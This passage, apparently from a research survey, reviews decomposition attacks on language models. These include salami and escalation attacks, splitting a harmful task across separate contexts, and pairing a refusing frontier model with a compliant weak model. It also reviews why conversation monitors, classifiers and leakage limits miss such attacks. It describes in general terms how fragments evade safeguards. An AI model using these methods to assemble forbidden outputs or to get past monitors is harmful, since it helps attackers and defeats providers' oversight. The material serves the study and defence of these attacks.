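where H is the harm of all n messages read as a single request. Suppose a model refuses any request that scores above 5 on some scale of harm. Six messages that each add 1 would get past it one at a time, but the six together score about 6, and the model would refuse them. The paper proves that if the assumption holds and the model reliably refuses anything above its threshold, the audit will stop every such attack before the conversation becomes more harmful than a request the model would accept outright.

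Many attacks still got through when Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested the audit with GPT-4o as both target and auditor. The audit lowered the success rate of their own salami attack from 87% to 48%, and that of a version that adapts to the model's replies from 91% to 65%. Crescendo fell from 64% to 38%, and CIA, another multi-turn attack, from 54% to 19%. In the abstract, they claim that the audit constrains the salami attack by "at least 44.8%", but this is the relative reduction for the non-adaptive version. The relative reduction for the adaptive version was 28.6%.

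One likely reason for the misses is that the audit leaves out the assistant's replies, which often contain the revealing words in an escalation attack. *THRD* (2026) proposes a defence that reads both sides of the conversation as a whole. It checks each reply after the assistant sends it and uses the result in its decision about the next turn.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues also tested the audit on 52 harmless prompts, and it refused none of them. With so few prompts, the true rate of false refusals could still be above 5%, a hundred times the share of traffic that Anthropic's production system flagged. To show that a defence's false refusal rate is as low as that share, researchers would have to test it on many thousands of ordinary conversations.

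### When a monitor should raise the alarm

Most tests of monitors measure whether they flag a harmful conversation at all. DecomposedHarm, for example, credits any flag up to the step that makes the harmful goal achievable, so a monitor that flagged the first message would get full credit. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) also examine when the monitor flags the conversation.

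The three University of Oxford researchers define a harm window for each transcript of an agent at work. The window opens when the agent first commits to doing something harmful and closes when it makes the tool call that carries out the attacker's overall goal. In one 72-message transcript, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls between those two points. A first flag at message 14, when the agent is still drafting the email, is too early, and one at message 71 is too late.

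For the benchmark's divided tasks, Pramod and colleagues took 582 harmful and 583 harmless task sequences from DecomposedHarm. Each harmful sequence contains three to thirteen requests, with a median of seven. The original sequences include only the user's messages, so the researchers had Google's Gemma 4 write the agent's replies and simulate the tool results. They compared monitors that read different amounts of each transcript. The table gives the results with Gemma 4 as the monitor. The recall and timing figures are for a monitor allowed to flag at most 10% of harmless transcripts.

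| What the monitor reads | What it judges | AUC | Recall | First flag inside the harm window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | The agent's action | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| The full history | Whether the tasks add up to harm | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| The full history | The agent's current action | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Passages quoted from the history | The quoted passages | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% |

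The first row is the most surprising, because a monitor that reads one agent message at a time, with no memory of the rest, still separates harmful from harmless transcripts well. The attacker divides the task so that each request looks innocent, but one of the actions the agent takes in response may be plainly harmful. The monitor also has many chances to detect the harm, because a transcript is flagged if any one message scores high enough. A stateless check can therefore catch a divided task if it judges what the agent does as well as what the user asks for.

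Real agents may reveal less to a monitor than these did. In some transcripts, the model that wrote the agent's side had been shown the attacker's goal and sometimes acted on it before the user asked. The monitor also reads the agent's announcements of what it is about to do, which might be more neutral if the agent knew only the current request. An attack made up of questions, like the ones about vinegar and onions, might never lead to a harmful action.

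Reading the full history cut the share of harmful transcripts that the monitor missed from about 22% to about 4%, a bigger improvement than the rise in AUC from 0.904 to 0.960 suggests. These miss rates are for a false-positive rate of up to 10%, a limit the paper sets to reflect how many alarms a provider can act on. However, Anthropic's production system has a flag rate of only 0.05%, and the comparison does not show how either monitor would perform at such a strict threshold.

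The timing results look much worse than the recall. Even the best monitor put its first flag inside the window on only 49.5% of the harmful transcripts. This monitor uses one model call to pick out relevant passages from the history and a second to score them. Its 49.5% is somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the threshold on the same transcripts they used for the test. When they fixed the threshold in advance, the Gemma monitors' timing scores fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

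Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early. An early flag on a harmful conversation is not a serious problem for a provider that only wants to prevent harm, and the limit on false positives means that the monitors were not simply flagging everything. But Pramod and colleagues examined a sample of 21 early flags and found that they often concerned preparatory steps that did no direct harm. In one case, nothing harmful had yet appeared in the transcript. A reviewer who received such a flag would have little evidence to confirm it and might close the case.

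The 16.6% score in the second row partly reflects how the score is defined. That monitor also judges the user's messages, and it often flagged the request just before the agent's first harmful commitment, which was one message too early to count. After the researchers adjusted for this, it did about as well as the monitor that reads the same history but judges only the agent's actions.

Judging actions has a clearer advantage against prompt injections hidden in tool results. On those transcripts, the monitor that checks whether the tasks are harmful in combination had an AUC of 0.521, hardly better than guessing, while the monitor that judges the agent's action had an AUC of 0.985. A provider that doesn't know which kind of attack to expect would therefore do better with the second monitor, since its AUC on divided tasks is only 0.008 lower.

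The monitors did badly on transcripts in which the agent refused. Pramod and colleagues copied the harmful transcripts but ended each copy with the agent refusing to take its first harmful step. On most of the models they tried, the monitors that judge actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these copies. The researchers count these flags as false alarms because the agent did nothing wrong. A provider looking for malicious users might still want these flags, since the user did ask for the harmful step.

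The benchmark has other weaknesses. Gemma 4 wrote all the transcripts and was also the main monitor, though other monitor models gave broadly similar results. Language models also marked where harm first appears, and when two of them labelled the same 40 transcripts, they chose exactly the same message in only 67.5% of them. Nobody tried to evade the monitors in the main tests, so a determined attacker might well do better than these figures suggest.

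Rereading also costs more as a transcript grows. If messages are of equal length, a monitor that reads each one once gets through n messages in a transcript of n. One that rereads everything after each new message has to get through

1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2

For the 72-message transcript, that is 2,628 messages instead of 72. The difference is smaller in practice because a monitor can skip some messages and can also be a small model. On divided tasks, the monitors that read the full history kept an AUC of at least 0.90 even when the researchers ran them on a 2-billion-parameter model.

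All the attacks in the benchmark take place in one transcript. Pramod and colleagues point out that an agent in charge of several others could give each of them a different fragment, so that none of their transcripts contained the whole task. A monitor that read those transcripts separately would have the same limitation as one that reads single messages. They suggest monitoring the agent in charge, because its own transcript contains every fragment. This works only if the provider can read that transcript, and an attacker may run the agent on their own computer.

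## Splitting a task across separate contexts and joining the answers outside

Splitting a task across separate contexts involves planning the requests, answering them and joining the answers. A strong model with safeguards answers the requests, and it can do so without any information about the planning or the joining.

Suppose the customer who wants the secret sauce recipe has a small language model on a laptop. The small model will answer anything but knows little about cooking, so its own attempts at the recipe are poor. The customer has it write a list of cooking questions, puts each one to the company's assistant in a new session, and pastes the answers back into the small model. The small model then uses the assistant's cooking knowledge to write out the recipe that the company wants to keep secret.

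### The conditions for a successful split

Pramod and colleagues define a divided attack by two conditions: no request achieves the harmful goal alone, and all the requests together do. They wrote the definition for a single conversation, but it carries over to separate contexts, where the attacker takes away the answers. If h is the goal and a₁ to aₙ are the answers, then

aᵢ ⊭ h for every i, and {a₁, …, aₙ} ⊨ h

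where ⊨ means "is enough to achieve". The cooking time for onions is not a recipe, and neither is the choice of vinegar, but a full set of such answers comes close.

It only comes close because somebody still has to know that the onions go in first. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, gave this knowledge its own place in the formula. They described "mosaic prompts", in which a user gets permissible pieces from a model in separate contexts and builds something forbidden out of them:

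w = S(e₁, …, eₙ)

Here w is the forbidden result, the e's are the pieces, and S is the structure that turns them into the result. The model provides the pieces, but the user normally has to provide S. The researchers note that Isaac Asimov described much the same loophole in his robot fiction, where several robots each perform a seemingly innocent act and together poison a person.

The condition on single fragments is also weaker than it seems, because a fragment can be too little to complete the task and still look suspicious. The question "what gives your secret sauce its colour?" is not enough to make the sauce, but it would still raise suspicion. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires more of the tasks in its benchmark. A filter that reads each request in isolation should allow every piece, the protected model must refuse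 the whole task when asked for it outright, and the attacker's own model must be unable to complete the task without help. If either of the last two requirements failed, the attacker would have no reason to split the task. The benchmark has 91 such tasks, split into 365 pieces, or about four each.

### Combining a capable model with a willing one

Glukhov and colleagues argued from theory and examples. A year later, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, measured what an attacker gains from a second model. They observed that many harmful tasks have a hard but harmless part and an easy but harmful part. A frontier model, one of the most capable available, can do the hard part, which contains nothing to refuse. A weaker model with little refusal training can do the harmful part.

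In the formal version, the attacker has access to a set of models. At each step the attacker looks at all the prompts and outputs so far, then picks a model and writes it a prompt. The attacker wins if an output passes a fixed test, such as whether it is a working hacking program, and loses after a given number of failures. If the set contains only one model, or copies of one, this is ordinary misuse of a single model. Any advantage from combining models must therefore come from the differences between them.

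Jones and colleagues divided tasks in two ways. In manual decomposition, a person chooses one way to split all tasks of the same type. For code with a deliberate security flaw, the frontier model wrote an ordinary program and the weak model added the flaw. The researchers tested this on 100 programming problems with three possible flaws each. For sexually explicit images, OpenAI's DALL-E 3 drew a harmless scene, and an open image model, Stable Diffusion v1.5, edited it.

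In automated decomposition, the weak model reads the harmful task and proposes three harmless tasks that resemble it, so nobody has to work out how to divide the task. The frontier model solves those three, and the weak model then attempts the original task with the solutions for reference. The frontier model's answers serve as worked examples rather than parts of the final result. The researchers used this method for 130 hacking programs and for tweets meant to turn particular readers against a politician. GPT-4 simulated those readers using old tweets from accounts linked to a Russian disinformation operation.

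Each experiment had two controls. In one, a single model attempted the whole task at once. In the other, a single model did every step of the divided task, which shows whether a gain comes from the second model or just from dividing the work.

| Task | Weak model + frontier model | Weak model alone | Weak model doing every step | Frontier model alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code with a planted flaw | Llama 2 70B + Claude 3 Opus | 2.0% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 42.7% |
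| Code with a planted flaw | Mistral 7B + Claude 3 Opus | 24.3% | 17.0% | 0.0% | 49.7% |
| Code with a planted flaw | Mixtral 8x7B + Claude 3 Opus | 25.3% | 16.3% | 0.0% | 31.3% |
| Explicit images, everyday activities | Stable Diffusion + DALL-E 3 | 1.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 14.0% |
| Explicit images, unrealistic settings | Stable Diffusion + DALL-E 3 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 30.0% |
| Explicit images, yoga poses | Stable Diffusion + DALL-E 3 | 0.0% | 12.0% | 1.0% | 54.0% |
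| Hacking programs | Mistral 7B + Claude 3 Opus | 2.3% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 5.4% |
| Hacking programs | Mixtral 8x7B + Claude 3 Opus | 10.8% | 8.5% | 1.5% | 21.5% |
| Manipulative tweets, one reader | Mistral 7B + Claude 3 Opus | 47.3% | 68.0% | 0.0% | 71.7% |
| Manipulative tweets, two readers | Mistral 7B + Claude 3 Opus | 17.7% | 25.3% | 0.0% | 33.7% |

The clearest example combines Llama 2 70B and Claude 3 Opus on tasks involving flawed code. Together they succeeded on 42.7% of the tasks. Opus alone succeeded on none because it refused every time. Llama alone refused only 3% but succeeded on just 3.3%, so it mostly failed for lack of ability.

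The split also depends on the weaker model complying. Llama 2 13B, which refuses more often than the larger version, declined about 84% of the time even when it only had to add a flaw to a program that Opus had written. Together, the two models succeeded on 4% of the tasks.

Automated decomposition helped less. Mixtral's success on hacking programs doubled with Opus's help, but Mistral 7B solved only about four more of the 130 tasks, which could easily be chance. When there was one reader to manipulate, most of the gain came from dividing the task, since Mistral 7B reached 68.0% on its own and Opus added less than four points. With two readers, Opus added more than eight. Jones and colleagues take this as a sign that the frontier model matters more on harder tasks.

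They also report that the attack improves as either model gets stronger, but the evidence that a stronger frontier model helps is thin. On flawed code, Llama 2 70B did nearly as well with Claude 3 Haiku (39.0%), the smallest of the three Claude models, as with Opus (42.7%). The difference is within the margin of error.

GPT-4 judged everything except the images, which the researchers labelled by hand without knowing how each had been made. Expert review of all 12,000 programs in the flawed-code experiment would have been too expensive, and even some of the researchers struggled to tell whether a program was correct. Still, judging errors are unlikely to explain a rise from 3% to 43%. The tweet results deserve less weight because both the readers and their reactions were simulated. The researchers also made only a weak attempt to jailbreak the frontier models, so a better jailbreak might have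 beaten the combination on some tasks.

### Tests on models from 2025 and 2026

Claude 3 and Llama 2 are now several generations old, but *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested the same method on newer models. It again paired a weak model that complies with harmful requests with a strong one that refuses them. The researchers chose 50 multiple-choice biology questions that weak open models usually got wrong and Claude models refused. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, split each question into sub-questions, sent these to the strong model, and used the replies to choose an answer.

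With GPT-5 as the strong model, the pair answered 45.3% of the questions correctly. GPT-5 got 1.3% right when asked directly, because it refused nearly everything, and the small model alone did about as well as random guessing. So the combination still worked against a much better guarded model. However, GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the sub-questions, so many of them did not pass as harmless.

Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, tested nine models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on two tasks: building a phishing kit and making a petrol bomb. Experts divided each task into parts, which the researchers sent in one prompt, over several turns of one conversation, or to a new agent for each part. Over 1,080 runs, average success was 18.7% with one prompt, 26% with several turns and 37.4% with separate agents, and the confidence intervals did not overlap. Jones and colleagues had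 not run this comparison, which keeps the parts the same and changes only how many of them each context contains.

Among the failed attempts, refusals became less common as the parts moved further apart. This fits the explanation that the models had less chance to recognise the whole task. But two of the nine models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, showed no meaningful rise in successful attempts, so separate contexts do not help against every model.

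The experiment replicates only part of the earlier work, because it has no weak model. The outputs were combined during scoring, when a judge model compared them with a checklist. The researchers counted an attack as successful if it met 50% of the items, so a successful attacker might still have to finish a phishing kit, for example. They also kept each attack within one family of models, and suggest that choosing a different model for each part may be more effective.

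### What each way of joining requires

Who joins the answers affects how much the attacker has to know and what the provider could later find.

| Who joins | What the joining requires | What the target model must understand | What can go wrong | What the provider has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target model | A prompt that leads it to join the fragments without refusing | The whole request | The disguise can lower the quality of the answer | The fragments and the answer in one context |
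| A person | Knowledge of how the answers fit together | Each question | The person may not notice an error or a missing piece | Separate questions and answers |
| A weaker model | Willingness, and enough ability to use the answers | Each question | The model may misuse correct answers | Separate questions and answers, with no record of the joining if the model runs elsewhere |
| Software | Instructions that someone wrote in advance | Each step | One failed or unexpected answer can stop the process | Separate steps, plus any files that the software leaves on the provider's systems |

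An attacker who joins the answers outside the target model may have every piece and still not get a working result. Sun and colleagues distinguish between receiving every required piece and having pieces that also pass their individual tests and work when assembled. For example, someone joining the sauce answers by hand may have one that assumes fresh tomatoes and another that assumes tinned.

A weaker model can do some of the work of organising the answers. In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024), Glukhov, Han and colleagues used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to question a larger, filtered model in rounds. After each reply, the small model extracted the part relevant to its goal, added it to its notes, and used the notes to write the next questions. At the end it answered the original question from the notes. The small model doesn't need a full list of questions at the start, but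 any detail it fails to copy into the notes is lost. A weak model can also fail at the last step, even with good material. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, Mistral 7B failed on about half the tasks even though it had Opus's programs to work from.

Willing models are not hard to find. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, and its safeguards are much easier to remove than a closed model's, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones as of November 2025. The joiner can therefore be far more capable than the 7-billion-parameter models in these experiments. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that nobody can centrally monitor open-weight models. If the attacker runs one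 at home, neither its developer nor the provider of the strong model gets a record of the joining.

Software can join the answers without judgement, but someone has to supply the whole structure in advance. Isak and Dressman used a program that started a new agent for each part and gave it only the earlier outputs needed for that part. If an early step failed, later agents lacked the information to continue. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a benchmark of divided tasks for agents, the pieces are instead combined in files in the agent's workspace. The provider may have access to those files, which would give it evidence of the joining outside the conversation.

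Isak and Dressman make a broader distinction between taking harm out of a system and putting it into one. If an attacker collects pieces of a phishing kit, only the attacker has the finished kit. But when an attacker gets coding agents to introduce a weakness into a company's software through a series of small changes, the company still has the code and can inspect the combined result. Inspection can still miss the weakness. In MOSAIC-Bench, an earlier test of such attacks on coding agents, model reviewers approved about a quarter of the vulnerable changes.

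Sometimes the provider has only one harmless-looking request to review. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, the frontier model received one ordinary programming problem for each piece of flawed code, a request any programmer might make, and everything harmful happened in the weak model. Even when there are several requests, the provider cannot tell from their text whether one person will combine the answers or several strangers will each use one.

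### When every model behaves as intended

One developer can argue that a frontier model is safe to release because it refuses harmful tasks, even if it could do them well, and another can argue that a weak model is safe because it would do them badly, even if it complies. Both arguments may be correct, but neither rules out an attacker with access to both models combining the ability of the first with the compliance of the second.

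The frontier model in such an attack works as its developer intended, refusing to write a hacking program but helping with a harmless programming task. The weak model also works as intended when it follows instructions, even if its developer would object to these particular ones. Jones and colleagues conclude that developers should test models in combination and continue to do so after release, because every new model creates new combinations with those already available.

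They describe this as misuse without jailbreaking, and argue that the risk would remain even if nobody could jailbreak the frontier model. Sun and colleagues also distinguish jailbreaks, which obtain prohibited content, from divided tasks, in which no single answer need be prohibited. Glukhov and colleagues likewise separate jailbreaks from attacks that infer a forbidden answer from permitted ones.

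The wider use of the word "jailbreak" has some merit. If a company tells its assistant to protect a secret recipe and a customer extracts it in twelve pieces, the company may reasonably feel that its protection has failed. The term is also already loose and covers many unrelated tricks.

But a jailbreak gets help that safeguards are meant to withhold. If the company is willing to let its assistant tell anyone how long to cook onions, that question is not a jailbreak, and neither are the other eleven. A developer can respond to a jailbreak by training the model to refuse similar inputs, but here that would mean training it to refuse questions about onions.

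Some cases fall between jailbreaks and cross-context splitting. Claude 3 Haiku refused about 85% of Jones and colleagues' hacking tasks when asked directly. When the prompt also included the model's own solutions to related harmless tasks, it refused about 55%, and its success rate rose from 3.8% to 10.8%. The final prompt stated the harmful request openly, and the added solutions made a guarded model more likely to comply. That is much closer to a jailbreak than to cross-context splitting, even though it began with separate, harmless requests. Splitting a task can also involve a small jailbreak, if the attacker rewords a fragment that the target model would normally refuse so that the model accepts it.

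### Whether the attacker needs the strong model

Someone who can work out the right questions and knows how to use the answers might not need the strong model. Glukhov and colleagues raise this problem in *LLM Censorship*. A model will supply every letter of the alphabet on request, but a user who can arrange the letters into a secret recipe must already have the recipe. They conclude that the practical risk has to be judged case by case. They also suggest that a user might sometimes learn how to arrange the pieces from the model itself, and so would need to know less beforehand.

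Jones and colleagues also accept that an attacker who can already produce a harmful output could "misuse" any model by having it copy the output, so their argument applies only to attackers with limited abilities. They say this limit is realistic when an attack has to run automatically, so that a person must fix the strategy in advance, or when models can do things that people cannot. Their experiments mostly concern automation.

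The results for hacking programs partly answer the objection. Mixtral chose the related tasks and used their solutions to write the final program. When it also solved the related tasks itself, it succeeded 8.5% of the time, no better than when it attempted the original task directly. When Opus solved them, Mixtral succeeded 21.5% of the time. Mixtral could evidently plan and combine answers well enough to benefit from solutions it could not produce itself.

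Brown and colleagues found something similar when they trained the small model to write better sub-questions. With OpenAI's o3 as the strong model, correct answers rose from 52.0% to 68.8%, although the small model still lacked the knowledge to answer the original questions. Knowing what to ask is therefore partly a separate skill from knowing the subject. However, their test makes joining the answers fairly easy, because picking one of several options with the help of notes takes less understanding than writing a working program or carrying out a laboratory procedure.

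Isak and Dressman's results are less informative about the objection, since experts divided both tasks. But one person can plan an attack and another can carry it out. In their manual experiments, Jones and colleagues used one way of dividing the work for all 300 combinations of problem and flaw. If a plan can be reused like this, the skill needed to devise it is a weaker barrier than it seems.

The objection is strongest when most of the difficulty is in combining the pieces. Mixtral failed on nearly four out of five hacking programs even when given Opus's solutions, and a novice given correct answers could easily do worse. The objection also holds for tasks that an unguarded model can complete alone, but the strong model's refusals were not preventing much in those cases. Such tasks will become more common as open-weight models improve.

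## Why checks on one context miss a task spread over several

Most safeguards on language models rest on the intent-in-context assumption, which is that whatever reveals a harmful purpose is present in the context they check. Brown and colleagues attribute this assumption to standard defences in general, which treat a harmful request as confined to a single context window. The assumption holds for reconstruction and escalation attacks but fails when an attacker puts each fragment of a task in a separate context.

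Suppose the customer who wants the secret sauce recipe opens a new session and asks only how long onions take to turn sweet.

| Safeguard | Where it looks for a harmful purpose | What it has to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The model's whole context | The company's instructions and the onion question |
| Input classifier | The prompt | The onion question |
| Exchange classifier | The prompt and the answer so far | The question and an answer about onions |
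| Conversation monitor | Every turn of the conversation | The same question and answer, because there are no earlier turns |

The sequential monitor that Chen and colleagues built for divided tasks has the same limitation, because in a new session it has only one prompt to read.

An attacker can also choose the fragments so that none of them reveals the purpose. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) does this for its 253 tasks by separating a capability from the specific values that make it harmful. For example, scaling up a recipe for a factory is an ordinary skill, and it harms the sauce company only when the recipe is its secret one. No subtask in the benchmark is meant to contain both the capability and those values.

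### Identical contexts get identical verdicts

A stateless check computes its verdict from the context and nothing else:

verdict = f(context)

Suppose two customers open new sessions and type the same question about onions. One is making dinner and the other is collecting the secret recipe. Both contexts contain the company's instructions followed by the same words, so a check limited to one context returns the same verdict for both, and the company can only serve both customers or refuse both. Better training changes the check, but its input is still the same for the cook and the attacker.

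Some checks involve chance, but the two customers still face the same probability of refusal. A check that refuses the onion question 30% of the time refuses 30% of the attackers and 30% of the cooks who ask it.

The attacker needs every fragment, so the company can stop the task by refusing just one of them. But it has to refuse that fragment to everyone who asks for it.

Checking the model's answer as well as the request doesn't solve this problem. Sun and colleagues prove that nothing a service computes from the requests alone, including draft answers, classifier scores and the model's activations, helps it tell whether someone will combine the answers elsewhere. An exchange classifier can still catch a harmful answer, but the answer in this example is harmless information about onions.

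The argument depends on some ordinary user sending the same text. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) claims only that, in a related case, someone investigating a break-in and someone committing one can submit the same attack code, and a filter that reads only the code cannot tell the two people apart. This does not mean that the two groups send the same requests in practice, or that the filter errs at any particular rate. How often their requests match has to be measured, and attackers can affect the result through their choice of wording.

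### The price of refusing one fragment

Sun and colleagues calculated how many ordinary requests a provider must refuse in order to stop split attacks. They assume the provider has far more information than a stateless check does, including every past request and exactly which piece of which task each one supplies. But they also assume that nothing in these records makes the attacker's request stand out, so if eleven people ask for the same piece and one is the attacker, each is equally likely to be the attacker. Finally, they assume that the attacker asks for each piece once, has no other way to complete the task, and uses each request for only one task.

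Suppose the recipe requires three answers, and 10, 20 and 50 ordinary customers ask for them in the same week. The cheapest way to stop the attacker is to refuse the question that only ten others ask. If the company refuses it half the time, it stops the attacker half the time and turns away five ordinary customers on average. With many tasks to protect, the lowest success rate the provider can achieve on its least protected task is

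success rate = max(0, 1 − B/D)

where B is the number of ordinary requests the provider is willing to refuse, and D is the sum of the smallest such costs for all the tasks (10 for the sauce recipe).

For the 91 tasks in their benchmark, the researchers collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces. To stop every attack, the provider would have to refuse D = 1,998 of these requests, or 17.5%. If it refused only 1%, the attacker's success rate would be about 94% under the formula.

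These percentages cover only requests for a piece that some attack needs, which may be a small part of a provider's traffic. They also depend on how many harmless requests the researchers generated for each piece (between 10 and 53), so they are not estimates for a real service. They do show that a provider gains little from a few refusals when it cannot target them at attackers.

### How much evidence one fragment provides

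Attackers may send a given fragment somewhat more often than ordinary users do, and a provider can use that difference. The numbers below are illustrative, not measured.

Suppose one user in 10,000 is an attacker, and an attacker is twice as likely as an ordinary user to send a given fragment. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the fragment doubles the odds that its sender is an attacker:

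1 : 9,999 → 2 : 9,999

If 100 of a service's million users are attackers, and 40% of the attackers and 20% of everyone else ask the onion question, then asking it raises the probability that a user is an attacker from 0.01% to 0.02%. Refusing to answer it would turn away 40 attackers and about 200,000 other users.

Now suppose the provider can link twelve such fragments to one user, and that each is independent evidence. The odds double twelve times, which multiplies them by 2¹² = 4,096:

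4,096 / (4,096 + 9,999) ≈ 29%

That is a good reason for someone to review the account, but not to close it automatically, because about seven in ten users with this record would be innocent.

The result depends heavily on how revealing each fragment is. If attackers are 1.2 times as likely as other users to send each one, twelve fragments multiply the odds by about 9, and the probability is still only 0.09%. The provider would need to link 46 such fragments to raise it above 29%.

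Multiplying the evidence from single questions also assumes that the questions are independent. People who cook tomato sauce may well ask about both vinegar and onions, so the second question adds less evidence than the first, and multiplying would overstate the total. It can also understate the total, because each of the twelve questions might be equally common among attackers and cooks while almost nobody except an attacker asks all twelve. The result would then give no reason for suspicion, but somebody who read the whole list might have one.

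A provider that relies on the text of requests therefore has to link them to tell this attacker from a cook. Even a complete record may not be enough if the provider cannot tell which accounts belong together. In an example from Sun and colleagues, separate users ask for pieces A, B and C. In one version, a single attacker controls all of these identities and combines the answers. In the other, they belong to strangers who never meet. The service's records are the same in both versions, so any rule based on those records has to treat them alike.

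### Measuring what an attacker learns

A test that looks for forbidden answers will miss an attack in which no single answer is forbidden. In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov and colleagues address this by distinguishing two kinds of attacker. A "security adversary" wants the model to produce one of a set of forbidden outputs, and either succeeds or fails. An "inferential adversary" wants to answer a forbidden question, and succeeds to the extent that the model's answers increase its confidence in the correct answer.

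They call their measure of this success impermissible information leakage. For a forbidden question q with a correct answer a*, it is

leakage = p(a* | h, q) × log [ p(a* | h, q) / p(a* | q) ]

Here p(a* | q) is the attacker's confidence in the correct answer at the start, h is the set of notes collected from the model, and p(a* | h, q) is the attacker's confidence after reading them.

The logarithm measures how many times more confident the attacker has become. It is the same for a rise from 10% to 90% as for one from 0.1% to 0.9%, since both are ninefold, even though the second attacker still has almost no idea of the answer. Multiplying the logarithm by the final confidence corrects for this, giving about 1.98 for the first attacker and 0.02 for the second.

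In one of the paper's examples, a small model began with 10% confidence in the correct answer to a biology question and 84% in a wrong one. After it asked a larger model about three of the options separately, its confidence in the correct answer rose to 98.5%, a leakage of about 2.25.

The measure works well when the questions are multiple-choice and the researchers can read the attacking model's probabilities. For an open-ended task, the general definition adds up the leakage over every answer that contains forbidden knowledge, so somebody has to specify those answers. A human attacker's confidence would also be much harder to measure.

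Brown and colleagues criticise the questions Glukhov and colleagues used, which were those that safety classifiers flagged in WMDP, a public test of knowledge related to weapons and cyberattacks. Brown and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the WMDP questions without refusing, and that splitting questions reduced accuracy when a model was willing to answer directly. Glukhov and colleagues' experiment is therefore better evidence that useful information gets past filters than that splitting questions helps an attacker much when a model has no filters.

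### Where the answers come together

Other researchers disagree about how to classify the attack described by Glukhov and colleagues. Mehta and colleagues list it among attacks that reassemble their fragments inside a single context window, while Brown and colleagues treat it as distributed over several contexts.

Glukhov and colleagues' algorithm supports Brown and colleagues, because the attacker's weaker model collects the target's answers and joins them. Glukhov and colleagues also write that their attacks "explicitly operate in distinct context windows" and do not depend on the target's earlier outputs, so this is cross-context splitting. The pieces end up together only in the context of the attacker's model, which the provider's safeguards have no access to.

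### Limiting the total leakage

Glukhov and colleagues propose a requirement for defences, which they call information censorship. For a forbidden question, expected leakage over k answers must stay below a limit ε. This must hold for any k questions an attacker might ask, and for every attacker in an assumed set, each defined by their initial beliefs.

Nobody could check every combination of k questions. The researchers therefore start with a defence that limits each answer to a leakage of ε and ask how much k answers could leak together. They assume that the attacker can put each question in an independent context, so the defence cannot adjust an answer to what it has already revealed. Their bound is

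total leakage ≤ kε + dependence between the answers

The last term is zero if the answers are deterministic, or independent of one another given what the attacker already believes. In that case, twelve answers with a limit of 0.1 each can leak at most 1.2 in total. To keep the total at 0.1, the provider would have to limit each answer to about 0.008. It would also need to know how many questions an attacker might ask, and an attacker with several accounts can ask more than any one account shows.

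The paper includes a simple defence that meets the limit for a single answer. With probability t the model's real answer goes through, and otherwise the user gets a safe reply, such as an empty one. If L is the most that one unprotected answer could leak, then

t = min(ε/L, 1)

Suppose L is 0.5. A limit of 0.1 gives t = 0.2, so four questions in five get no real answer. If the limit instead applies to the total across twelve answers, only one question in sixty gets a real answer. When the safe reply is worthless to honest users, their benefit falls in the same proportion. The loss affects only the questions to which the provider applies the defence, but defending against a split attack would mean applying it to the question about onions too.

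A more general result covers any defence that meets the single-answer limit. It assumes that an honest user's benefit can be measured as information gained about the user's own question. That benefit is at most the sum of three quantities:

- ε, the leakage limit.
- The uncertainty that would remain about the user's question if the forbidden answer were known.
- What the model's reply reveals about permissible answers to the forbidden question.

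The bound uses the forbidden question and attacker that make the last two quantities smallest together. If a customer asks where the company's founder was born, the secret recipe doesn't contain the answer, so keeping the recipe secret puts little limit on how useful the response can be. If a cook asks how long to cook the onions for a sauce just like the company's, the answer is part of the recipe, so the second quantity is zero.

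Both results are upper limits, so they do not show how much a real attacker would learn or how much usefulness a real service would have to give up. The proofs also treat the attacker's beliefs and the model's answers as parts of one consistent probability distribution, but neither people nor language models reliably update their beliefs that way.

Glukhov and colleagues compare the problem to one in data privacy. Removing names from a dataset did not protect people, because others could still identify them by combining it with other data. Differential privacy, which adds noise to limit what a person's data can reveal, was a response to such attacks. The comparison helps explain why safe pieces can make an unsafe whole, but it is less encouraging as a model for a defence. A little noise hardly changes an average over thousands of people, but a customer who gets an empty reply loses the whole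 answer.

### Whether a fragment reveals its purpose

Fragments of real harmful tasks often look somewhat suspicious on their own. In Brown and colleagues' biology test, GPT-5 answered fewer than half of the sub-questions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 42%. A detector trained on such fragments did better than chance, though worse than on jailbreaks.

Attackers cannot always remove these traces, because each context has to contain everything the target needs to give a useful answer. Some of Glukhov and colleagues' attacks failed for this reason. In one, the small model's questions were about values in a computer program but left out the program, and the target replied that it had no code to look at. Including the code would have made the questions answerable but also shown the target more of the original task. Mehta and colleagues describe a similar problem with rewording, which can make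 a fragment so mild that the target no longer recognises it as a request.

Attackers can experiment until they find fragments that work. Mehta and colleagues reworded theirs until a safety judge accepted them, so by design that judge performs near chance on the finished dataset. Brown and colleagues found that dividing a question into more parts made the parts look more like harmless questions and led to more correct answers. Sun and colleagues screened 491 artificial programming tasks for their benchmark. For 262 of them (53%), every piece came back working on the first try and the pieces worked together. They dropped the rest because the code or its assembly failed its tests.

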